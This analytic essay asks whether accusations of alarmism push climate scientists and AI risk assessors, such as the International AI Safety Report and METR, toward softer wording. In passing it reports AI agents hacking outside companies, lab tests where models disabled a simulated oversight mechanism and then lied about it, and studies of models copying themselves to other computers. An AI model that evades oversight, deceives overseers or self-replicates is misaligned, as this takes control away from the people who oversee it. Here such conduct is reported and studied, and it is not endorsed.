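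The scenarios for the IPCC's seventh report, expected in 2028 or 2029 (Utrecht University, *New global emission scenarios*), no longer include the old highest-emissions scenario. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) says that emissions that high "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends. The new highest scenario leads to 3.3 °C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.6–4.9 °C for the highest scenarios of the three previous generations (Hausfather, 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). Pielke, a longstanding critic of how researchers used the old scenario, notes that even the new one is meant for exploration and not as a reference.

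Current policies would lead to about 2.9 °C of warming, 1.7 °C less than under SSP5-8.5. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7 °C of that difference to real progress. The remaining degree was never likely to happen, so anyone who took the old scenario as a forecast expected far too much warming. But emissions are only one source of uncertainty. WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* points out that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 under the new high scenario if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. The IPCC has also raised its estimates of the risks at any given level of warming, which fits what Freudenburg and Muselli found in articles about the implications of warming.

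In May 2026 President Trump claimed that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" His attack can't have caused scientists to drop the old high-end scenario, because they had circulated drafts of the new scenarios in 2023 and 2024. Contrarians had complained about the old scenario before then, but so had mainstream researchers, and Van Vuuren and colleagues gave explicit reasons for dropping it. They also replaced the lowest scenario with one that has somewhat higher emissions. By Lewandowsky's criteria the revision is not seepage, although Van Vuuren and colleagues admit that what counts as plausible is "a subjective judgment".

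### Restraint without attackers

The evidence for underestimation is therefore good for sea level and ice but weak for temperature, and the way researchers used emissions scenarios is evidence against it. Where scientists did underestimate, Brysse and colleagues mainly blame scientists' professional values. Scientists learn to be dispassionate and to distrust surprising claims, and they usually treat a false alarm as a worse mistake than a missed danger. The 5% standard for statistical significance prevents many false discoveries, but it can also leave a real danger unreported when the evidence for it is only moderately good.

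Their best example comes from a field that no industry was attacking. In 1980 researchers proposed that a giant meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, and many geologists resisted the idea, partly because it seemed too dramatic. One palaeontologist described his colleagues as following a "principle of minimum astonishment". Scientists can evidently be restrained even without contrarians. But geologists had a particular reason to distrust catastrophes, which they associated with religious accounts of the earth. And the chemists who believed in polywater, a supposed new form of water, showed no such restraint. Two chosen examples can't establish how strong the habit is across science.

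Brysse and colleagues give two other reasons for doubting that attack is the main cause. The underestimation began before the theft of the East Anglia emails, and the IPCC's authors come from all over the world, whereas the attacks were worst in the United States. Neither reason is decisive, because contrarians were already accusing climate scientists of alarmism in 1989, and American scientists help write the IPCC's reports, so their caution could affect the text that all the authors sign.

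Some of the scientists they interviewed did blame attacks. After the IPCC's 1995 report, the fossil fuel industry vilified Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter that attributed warming to humans. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought this had made later authors much more cautious. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many scenarios scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures the IPCC published. He attributed this to a fear of crying wolf, which contrarians, colleagues, or both could provoke.

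### What would tell the two apart

Restraint and attack are hard to separate in climate science because both would lead scientists to understate the danger. The most informative cases would be fields where the public accuses scientists of playing down a danger, because attack would then push them to overstate it. If they still underestimated it, restraint would be the better explanation, and if they began to overestimate it, attack would be. The Italian seismologists after the L'Aquila earthquake might be such a case. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable pressure on ozone scientists to be more dramatic.

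Another method is to compare topics that contrarians attack with topics they leave alone. The topics would need to be about equally difficult, and scientists would need to have made predictions about both that can now be checked. Otherwise the comparison fails in the same way as the one between temperature and ice sheets. Medimorec and Pennycook foresaw this problem with their own proposal for a third report, since any difference in language might come from the subject rather than the politics.

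Successive drafts would allow a closer comparison, because the subject and often the authors stay the same. Suppose contrarians attack one chapter of an assessment between two drafts. Researchers could measure the share of statements that the authors weakened without citing new evidence, both in that chapter and in chapters that nobody attacked. If the share were 15% in the attacked chapter and 5% in the others, the difference of ten percentage points would be a rough estimate of the attack's effect. The comparison with other chapters is necessary because authors always soften some claims during review. The people who judge whether new evidence justified a change should not know which chapter contrarians had attacked.

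None of the studies that Lewandowsky and colleagues cite as signs of contrarian influence on assessments makes a comparison of this kind. The closest to a before-and-after case is an ozone example from Brysse and colleagues. In January 1992 NASA scientists found very high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over the Arctic, and in February they warned in a press release that a large ozone hole could form that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf to serve an environmental agenda, and at least one government scientist joined in the mockery. A NASA spokesman then said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

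The spokesman described a change of policy that followed an attack, which the studies of language cannot show. But the prediction had also failed, and an agency might become more careful after a public mistake even if nobody mocked it. The two causes may be hard to separate even with good data, because a scientist who joined NASA some years later would have learned to wait for a complete story as part of the job, and would probably have called it ordinary scientific caution.

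## Accusations of doomerism and hype against people who assess AI

Critics also publicly accuse people who assess artificial intelligence of exaggeration, so seepage might affect them too. These assessors judge what AI systems can do and what risks they carry. They include the experts who write the International AI Safety Report, the government institutes that test new models, and METR, an American non-profit that runs its own tests. Critics use "doomer" for someone they think exaggerates the danger from AI, usually the danger that it will escape human control, and "hype" for exaggerated claims about what AI can do. An assessor who reports that a model can break into company networks can face both accusations, because the finding describes both an ability and a danger.

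### Doomers and regulatory capture

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an early version of the doomer accusation in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He divided people who warn about AI into sincere believers and opportunists who expect to profit from regulation. He told readers to discount professional AI safety experts and risk researchers because they were "paid to be doomers".

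At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He added that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made that suspicion explicit in October 2025. After Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote about his "appropriate fear" of the technology, Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets its regulators to serve its own interests.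 Fortune (2026) explains Sacks's version, in which Anthropic frightens the government into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and so eliminates smaller competitors. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that Sacks called this regulatory capture too.

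The mechanism is plausible, because following rules costs a big company a smaller share of its revenue. If outside tests cost $5 million, a company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. But a company can profit from a rule even when the danger it addresses is real. Sacks's critics could also question his own motives. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) pointed out that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology interests.

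The accusations became much harsher in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the alarm, and President Trump called fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" and put it in the same category as climate change (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

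Other officials blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good and has funded a lot of AI safety research. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo by a Trump political adviser, circulating in the White House, that accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline". It also quotes a Democratic donor with money in an AI company who called the movement's claims about AI safety "bullshit", so the accusation is not confined to one party.

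The same officials take some dangers seriously. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks complained of something "almost like a moral panic" but compared Anthropic's Mythos model to a cyber weapon. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised alarmism in an October interview, but also said that the United States would propose a warning system for AI incidents to China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). An American assessor can therefore report that a model is good at hacking without much risk of being called a doomer, but reporting that a model might escape human control is riskier. If the accusations influence assessors, they should affect statements about loss of control much more than statements about hacking.

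### Whether alarm is advertising

Some critics regard the warnings as hype. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia share the same inflated belief in AI's power. They think both groups distract from the harm companies are already doing with AI, for instance to workers. On this view, a company that warns that its product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Cal Newport, a professor of computer science, accused AI leaders of "doom trolling" in an interview described in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026).

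Critics disagree about whether alarm is good for business. Fortune reports a complaint that Amodei had turned the public against AI and increased opposition to data centres, which was causing problems for AI companies. Curi and Caputo think the political attacks on Amodei should worry investors as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public. Both sides could be right, since the same warning might impress investors and repel everybody else. Coxon, who had just given up his job, insisted that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" (The Washington Times, 2026).

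A better argument for doubting the companies' sincerity is that they could stop. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for an exemption from competition law or a new approval process in return. The companies usually answer that a developer who slows down alone falls behind. That is a coherent reason to keep going while asking for rules that bind everyone, though it is also convenient for them. Whether the companies are sincere doesn't settle how dangerous AI is, because insincere people can give accurate warnings.

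The complaint about hype does apply to some assessment. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that parts of today's AI evaluation system grew out of companies' efforts to market new models with scores on coding and mathematics tests. Eric Syphard, the head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told her that many evaluations leave out how often a model creates security holes in software, or how much its answers vary. An assessor can report a high score accurately and still leave readers thinking that the model is more dependable than it is.

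Critics who dismiss AI's abilities altogether have a much weaker case than they had in 2023. In September 2026, Amodei's rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for slower development after AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked outside companies several times. Software that can do this is not just marketing, whatever one thinks of the longer-term predictions.

### Critics with a case to answer

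Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that AI's supposed threat to humanity was "complete B.S." He thinks that language models lack lasting memory, a grasp of the physical world and a real ability to plan, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. The claim about planning is less plausible now, since an agent that breaks into another company's computers evidently plans to some extent. The claim about dominance is harder to test. Many researchers who worry about AI reply that a system with no desire to dominate might still resist being switched off, because that would prevent it from finishing its task.

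The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more developed case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They first distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products. New methods may arrive every few months, but hospitals, courts and factories change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too.

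They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do only what its surroundings allow, so people can keep control by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. They would put many of the defences against misuse outside the model. A request for a persuasive email may give the model no way to detect that the sender is a fraudster, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud. They would prefer governments to make society resilient to many kinds of failure rather than restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because they think such restrictions would concentrate power and create new weak points.

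The argument depends on whether organisations will keep AI under close control and whether AI will speed up its own adoption. The hacking episodes count somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor on control, because leading developers were running the agents and ought to be better than most at containing them. The episodes count less against the prediction about the economy, because a system can escape from a test and still take twenty years to change how hospitals work.

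If an assessor lowered an estimate of near-term disruption in response to this essay's argument, that would not be seepage by Lewandowsky's criteria. It would be seepage if the assessor lowered the estimate because being called a "doomer" had become embarrassing. The two revised estimates might be identical, so anyone looking for seepage has to check the reasons the assessor gave.

### Attacks on the assessors themselves

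Politicians and investors have aimed most of these accusations at companies and campaigners, but the seepage hypothesis requires the pressure to reach the people who write assessments. The clearest case of this is METR. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators such as METR the same access as an employee, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In response, the *New York Post* article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026) called METR's staff "woke elitists" and traced the organisation's roots to effective altruism. Sacks also questioned METR's independence.

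Barrabi's complaints about open borders and pronouns have no bearing on whether METR tests models well, but the complaints about its connections deserve an answer. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

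METR takes no money from leading AI developers, according to Curi. Its website lists donors including Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which have long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. It also lists Britain's AI Security Institute and mainstream foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. A donor who fears catastrophe may prefer to fund evaluators who find danger, so it is fair to ask about METR's funding. But the worry applies more to what evaluators choose to study than to the result of any particular test, which others can try to repeat if they have access to the model.

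*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the work of more than 100 experts. Its advisory panel has representatives nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Bengio, who chairs the report, has faced attacks too. In October 2023, shortly before the British summit that led to the report, LeCun wrote on social media that Bengio, Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark were giving "ammunition" to companies lobbying against open AI research. LeCun was accusing Bengio of being useful to those companies, not of being dishonest.

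*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) made a different kind of accusation against the UN's scientific panel on AI, alleging that it had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts". Three days earlier, the panel had warned against "apocalyptic" language about AI (Deccan Chronicle, *Facts Over Fear*, 2026), so assessors can evidently accuse others of doomerism as well as be accused of it. The warning came a week after Trump's "hoax" remarks, but the timing doesn't show that the remarks caused it, since many AI researchers disliked apocalyptic language long before September.

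### What the attacks have cost

The most visible setback so far is a loss of government support. The United States backed the first International AI Safety Report in 2025 but declined to back the second in February 2026, as Bengio confirmed. The American and British governments have also removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Accusations of doomerism may not have caused either change. The Trump administration has withdrawn from other international projects too, and a government may think that another body should do the work.

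METR seems to have gained access since the attacks. Anthropic followed through on Amodei's proposal, announcing in October that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and OpenAI announced an agreement with METR and three other evaluators in November. METR is more likely to lose out on official recognition than on access. Curi describes a race to become the trusted evaluator of AI systems while Washington decides what to do, and some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Contractors and start-ups want the role, and one former Trump adviser suggested giving it to the programmer John Carmack. If METR missed out because of its reputation, the harm would be real but hard to distinguish from losing an ordinary competition.

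There is thus little evidence that any assessor has lost money or a job because of the accusations. But many of the health researchers in Kempner's survey began to censor their grant proposals even though they had not lost their funding.

### Complacency and capture by the companies

AI assessors and safety researchers also face the opposite accusation, that they do too little about the danger. In October 2026 Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. He evidently thought that their talents and reputations helped the companies more than they restrained them. Like Sacks, Bengio pointed to the gap between what the companies say about the danger and what they do, but he wanted the companies to take their own warnings seriously, whereas Sacks wanted the public to dismiss them. Staff who stay can answer that somebody else would do their job with less care. Bengio has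 not softened his own warnings. In a CBS News interview that November, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he was still worried that society was unprepared.

A related charge is that evaluators lend companies respectability. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and close ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also compares METR with accountants, who would have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

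In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a similar complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. He describes people moving between companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the forum's rules on independence with an invented example. An evaluator called Andy is testing a company run by his sister when she offers him a job at four times his salary. He also worries that the company will not invite him back after an unfavourable report, so he writes a favourable one. Bak-Coleman thinks the forum's employment check would miss a pending job offer, and that its rules cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access.

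Bak-Coleman suspects evaluators of being soft on companies, but he also rejects the fears that many of them hold, and calls claims that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank claims". An evaluator who tried to satisfy every critic would have to answer several different kinds of criticism at once.

| Accusation | Easiest way for an assessor to avoid it |
|---|---|
| Doomerism | Describe the danger as smaller or less certain |
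| Hype | Claim less for what AI systems can do |
| Alarm as advertising | Avoid sounding like the companies |
| Complacency | Describe the danger as larger or more urgent |
| Capture by the companies | Criticise their systems more harshly |

Assessors who criticized a company's safety practices more harshly would counter accusations of capture but invite accusations of doomerism. As with climate scientists, the accusation that would hurt them most can be expected to influence them most. Which accusation that is depends on who provides their funding, their access and their next job.

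### How the pressure differs from the pressure on climate scientists

Climate scientists agree that greenhouse gases are warming the planet, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement about catastrophic risk. Two winners of the same Turing Award hold opposite views on it. This lack of agreement makes seepage harder to demonstrate, because Lewandowsky's criteria require a departure from the field's earlier norms and AI assessment is too young to have many. It could also make seepage happen more easily. A climatologist under pressure can rely on well-tested physics, whereas an AI assessor can weaken almost any statement about catastrophe and sincerely regard the change as scientific modesty.

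Disagreement also makes it harder for assessors to know what their colleagues think. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Hansen reported something similar about climatologists in the late 1980s. Coxon's account is one person's impression, and it is more about people who build AI than people who assess it. If it is accurate, assessors who judge expert opinion by public statements will underestimate how many of their colleagues are worried.

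The biggest difference from climate science is that AI companies have issued warnings themselves. The fossil fuel industry attacked climate scientists, while AI executives have asked governments to help slow their own industry. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling racing ahead at all costs "absurd". An assessor who reports a serious risk is hard to dismiss as a crank if the chief scientist of the company being assessed agrees, and this should weaken seepage.

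An assessor who wants to look independent of AI companies may avoid conclusions that Anthropic has already announced, even when the evidence supports them. Climate scientists never had to worry that a frightening result would make them sound like an oil company. Assessors also cannot count on support from every large company, because Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are promoting a more cheerful message about AI.

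The accusation of doomerism comes from people with more power than most climate contrarians had in 2015. This should make deliberate caution more common, particularly among staff of American government institutes, since the US president calls the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. The pressure is weaker on METR, which depends on private donors. Such caution, like the deletion of "climate change" from grant proposals, would not be seepage in the original sense, but it could weaken the published assessments just as much.

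AI assessors often depend on companies for access, a source of pressure with no close parallel in climate science. Anyone can download the main temperature records, but an evaluator usually needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model or how the company trained it. The fear of losing that permission would push assessors towards leniency even if nobody called them doomers. Researchers who found AI evaluations becoming milder would have to rule out this explanation before attributing the change to public attacks.

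Assessors also learn about some of their mistakes much sooner. If an evaluator says that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, someone may prove otherwise within months, whereas climatologists waited years to learn how the slow warming after 1998 would end. Frequent correction should limit seepage in findings about what AI can do, but it does little to protect estimates of the chance that AI escapes human control, because nobody can check a low estimate against an event that has not happened.

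Accusations of complacency should also weaken seepage. Lewandowsky and his co-authors thought that no significant contrarian groups were exaggerating climate change, but AI assessors hear from Bengio, Coxon and others that the danger is greater than most people admit. Many also work among people who share that worry, so being called a doomer by Sacks may do little harm to their standing among friends and could even improve it. This is a guess, since nobody has yet asked them.

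The attacks on AI assessors are also recent. Andreessen's essay is only three years old, and the campaign against METR began in September 2026, whereas seven years passed between Carter's article and the IPCC's chapter on the hiatus. AI assessors have had little time to absorb their critics' assumptions without noticing, although they could have started choosing their words more carefully immediately.

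## Whether AI assessments have become more defensive

No one seems to have published a study of seepage among AI assessors, though researchers have counted the cautious words in climate assessments and interviewed climate scientists about their critics. The International AI Safety Report is the best material for a first look, because Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition and each covers many of the same risks. Readers can compare the wording across editions and ask whether any change meets Lewandowsky's criteria: the language came from outside the field or from a few dissenters, and it departs from earlier norms without good reason.

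No edition predates the accusations. The first came out in May 2024, eleven months after Andreessen's essay and seven months after LeCun accused Bengio of giving "ammunition" to lobbyists. Comparing the editions can therefore show only what happened as the accusations intensified, not how the same experts would have written before they began.

### Three editions compared

Bengio's team published an interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), a full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and a second full report in February 2026. The table shows their closest matching statements side by side.

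| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' views on losing control of AI | implausible, likely, or "low-likelihood" but severe | implausible, likely, or "modest-likelihood" but severe | implausible, or likely enough to merit attention because so severe |
| Current systems and loss of control | no significant risk | not capable of it, but rudimentary versions of some relevant abilities | not capable of it, but early signs of relevant abilities |
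| Future progress | slow, rapid or extremely rapid | slow, rapid or extremely rapid | may plateau, continue or accelerate dramatically |
| Hacking | no substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | capable of tasks of low and medium complexity | criminals and state-linked groups actively use AI |

The first row contains the best candidate for seepage. In 2024 and 2025 the writers listed three groups of experts, one of which thought loss of control likely. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed only two, neither of which simply thought it likely. An assessor tired of being called a doomer might make that edit.

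But the earlier change, from "low" to "modest", went the other way, when the accusations were already common. The 2026 chapter also adds alarming material, including laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Writers who wanted to reassure their critics would probably have given this material less space.

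The first edition, Bengio's interim report, was the most guarded. Its short chapter on loss of control called the risk or its likelihood "highly contentious" three times and said twice that expert opinion cannot replace research. If assessors had gradually absorbed their critics' assumptions, the later editions should have been more guarded than the first.

To some extent, the table fits the prediction that accusations of doomerism would soften statements about loss of control more than statements about hacking. The statements on hacking became stronger in every edition, while those on loss of control first became stronger and then vaguer. But the evidence alone would have produced the same difference. By 2026, criminals were using AI in real attacks, and an AI agent in a competition had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, while loss of control was still a forecast.

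In January 2025, Bengio's team wrote that expert opinion and the available evidence supported slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress alike, a range so broad that hardly any outcome could contradict it. A timid committee might choose such a range to avoid offending anyone, but an honest committee might also choose it because its members can't agree. The team was more definite in 2026, when it wrote that events since the previous edition had largely matched that edition's rapid trajectories, and it did not play this down.

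### Other reasons for the changes

The reviewers changed between editions. Bengio excluded companies from reviewing the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers of the January 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined them for the 2026 edition. If a sentence became milder after 2024, a company's comment might be as good an explanation as accusations in the press.

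In 2026, Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the subject matter, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. They explained that other bodies, such as the UN's scientific panel, covered the wider effects. A team afraid of being called "doomers" would probably have done nearly the reverse, for example by keeping the familiar harms and shortening the chapter on losing control.

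Lewandowsky's first criterion is especially hard to apply here, because some of the people who doubt the more dramatic forecasts help write the assessment. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser on all three editions, and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on "AI as Normal Technology", was in the writing group for the last two. When their view that adoption will be slow appears in the report, it comes from contributors rather than outside critics. Climate contrarians had no comparable role in the IPCC's chapter on the hiatus.

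Some differences in wording may mean nothing. In the 2026 edition, a summary box says computing power for training could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the text a page or so later says roughly 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. The two figures may rest on different assumptions. Still, if figures within one edition can differ by a factor of 24, a changed adjective between editions is weak evidence of anything. The adjectives are also hard to check afterwards because the report gives no percentages for "low" or "modest", unlike the IPCC, which gives them for "likely".

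### An objection to the tone

The clearest record of a dispute over wording is on the "Differing views" page at the end of the interim report. Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who represented Ireland on the advisory panel, called the general tone "excessively negative". He thought readers might conclude that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's influence on policymakers.

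Seoighe did not dispute any finding, and nothing suggests that he was repeating an outside accusation. But he asked how the report would sound to its audience, and assessors who think about that are open to seepage, because an accurate sentence can still seem too gloomy for the ministers who will read it.

In the next edition, Bengio's team added a warning that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and wrote that people's choices would determine AI's future. This looks like a response to Seoighe, though the interim report already contained a similar passage. If it was, it did no harm, because the team lowered no estimate of risk and even replaced "low-likelihood" with "modest-likelihood".

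The objection resembles the German government's complaint about "hiatus", but historians can learn more from the German complaint because the IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments. The later editions of the AI report have no page of differing views, so readers can't tell whether everyone agreed or the disagreements went unrecorded. If the AI report's secretariat released its drafts and the comments on them, researchers could check whether the writers weakened claims about loss of control more often than claims on subjects that attract no ridicule.

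### The renamed institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that they would no longer limit innovators.

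The British change came three days after Vance's "hand-wringing about safety" remark in Paris. That is very little time to rename and redirect a government body, so ministers had probably decided earlier. They may still have been responding to the same change of mood.

Neither renaming is seepage, because seepage is inadvertent and ministers chose these names on purpose and announced their reasons. The assessors' employer introduced the word "security", and the assessors did not adopt it themselves under pressure from critics.

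Seepage could still follow later. "Security" suggests an enemy, such as a hacker or a terrorist, while "safety" also covers systems that go wrong without anyone intending harm. An evaluator who works for years at a security institute might come to regard accidents as somebody else's subject without deciding to. Researchers could test this by comparing how much of each institute's research deals with accidents and loss of control before and after the change.

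The little evidence available about Britain is reassuring. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results that the institute published in 2025, under its new name, on whether AI models could copy themselves to other computers and keep running there. This is research on loss of control, which is very far from ordinary security work. The institute also still helps run the International AI Safety Report, which has kept "safety" in its title.

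### Whether AI progress "hit a wall"

The nearest parallel to the hiatus is the claim that AI progress had hit a wall. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the field's methods, used the phrase in the title of a 2022 essay. The phrase became common in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved less than expected. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from the usual way of enlarging models had levelled off. The claim returned in August 2025, when many users found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing and Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better.

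The evidence in 2024 concerned only pre-training, the first stage of development, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Developers had found scaling laws that relate computing power to a model's performance. Ten times the computing power brings a fairly predictable improvement, but the next such improvement requires ten times as much again. A company can therefore feel that it is getting less and less for its money even when its results match the scaling law exactly.

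That seems to be roughly what happened to Orion, which OpenAI released in early 2025 as GPT-4.5 and later withdrew. The model fell short of the company's expectations. According to Bengio and colleagues, however, its technical improvements were consistent with the scaling laws, and its withdrawal suggests only that more scale may not always pay. As with the hiatus, people used one phrase to mean that progress had stopped, that it had slowed, or that it had fallen short of what somebody expected.

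Meanwhile, developers were getting large gains by letting finished models use more computing power while answering, to work through problems in steps. Someone who looked only at pre-training missed these gains, much as someone who looked only at surface temperatures missed the heat going into the oceans. The comparison with GPT-5 was misleading for the same reason. GPT-5 was probably trained with less computing power than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on a range of tests, including one of advanced science questions, so the comparison was weak evidence on whether larger models had stopped improving.

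The November talk of a wall in AI progress also lasted only about six weeks. Work on the January 2025 report ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3. Bengio added a note at the front, in which he wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

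New models arrive at intervals, so a short record of AI progress is misleading even if the pace has not changed. If a new leading model came out every six months and could complete tasks twice as long as the last one could, the length of the tasks would quadruple every year, but anyone who measured progress between two releases would find none. The real trend is similar. Bengio and colleagues cite a study by METR in which the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019. By their account, AI agents went from tasks of under ten minutes to tasks of about half an hour in roughly a year, and that year included August 2025, when AI had supposedly hit a wall.

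### What assessors made of the claim

In the January 2025 edition, Bengio's team wrote that a breakdown of the main scaling laws had not been scientifically established, "despite ongoing news reports". Unlike climate scientists writing about the hiatus, they did not give the supposed slowdown a name, dates or its own box in a chapter.

In October 2025, two months after the disappointment over GPT-5, the team issued an extra update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). They wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. In PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio said capabilities had improved "rapidly and consistently" since January. A second update in November, also titled *International AI Safety Report* (2025),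 covered how companies and governments manage the risks, so it adds little to the comparison.

The 2026 edition does include a plateau among its four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD developed. In the first, progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. Giving that outcome the same space as the other three may make it seem more probable than the evidence suggested. But six months before the headlines about a wall, Bengio's interim team had reported that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome. The idea therefore did not come from those headlines, so the stall scenario does not count as seepage under Lewandowsky's test of origin.

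Events since then have weakened the claim. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that in March 2026 the leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, although people could solve every part of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that by November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard version. Test designers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new test start near zero by design, and a critic who always cites the newest test can always show that AI is hopeless at something. Companies can mislead in the other direction by citing tests that their models have already mastered.

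Marcus and the journalists were partly right, however. Pre-training alone does seem to have begun yielding less improvement for the resources it uses, and developers responded by relying more on other methods. It was reasonable to report this, but not to conclude that AI as a whole had stopped improving. Assessors mostly distinguished between the two claims, which is the best evidence so far that seepage is not inevitable when a field's critics have a catchy phrase.

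### What AI researchers think their colleagues believe

Pluralistic ignorance is easier to test in AI than in climate science because researchers have already run the right kind of survey. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked natural language processing researchers what they thought about several controversies and how they expected everyone else to answer (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022).

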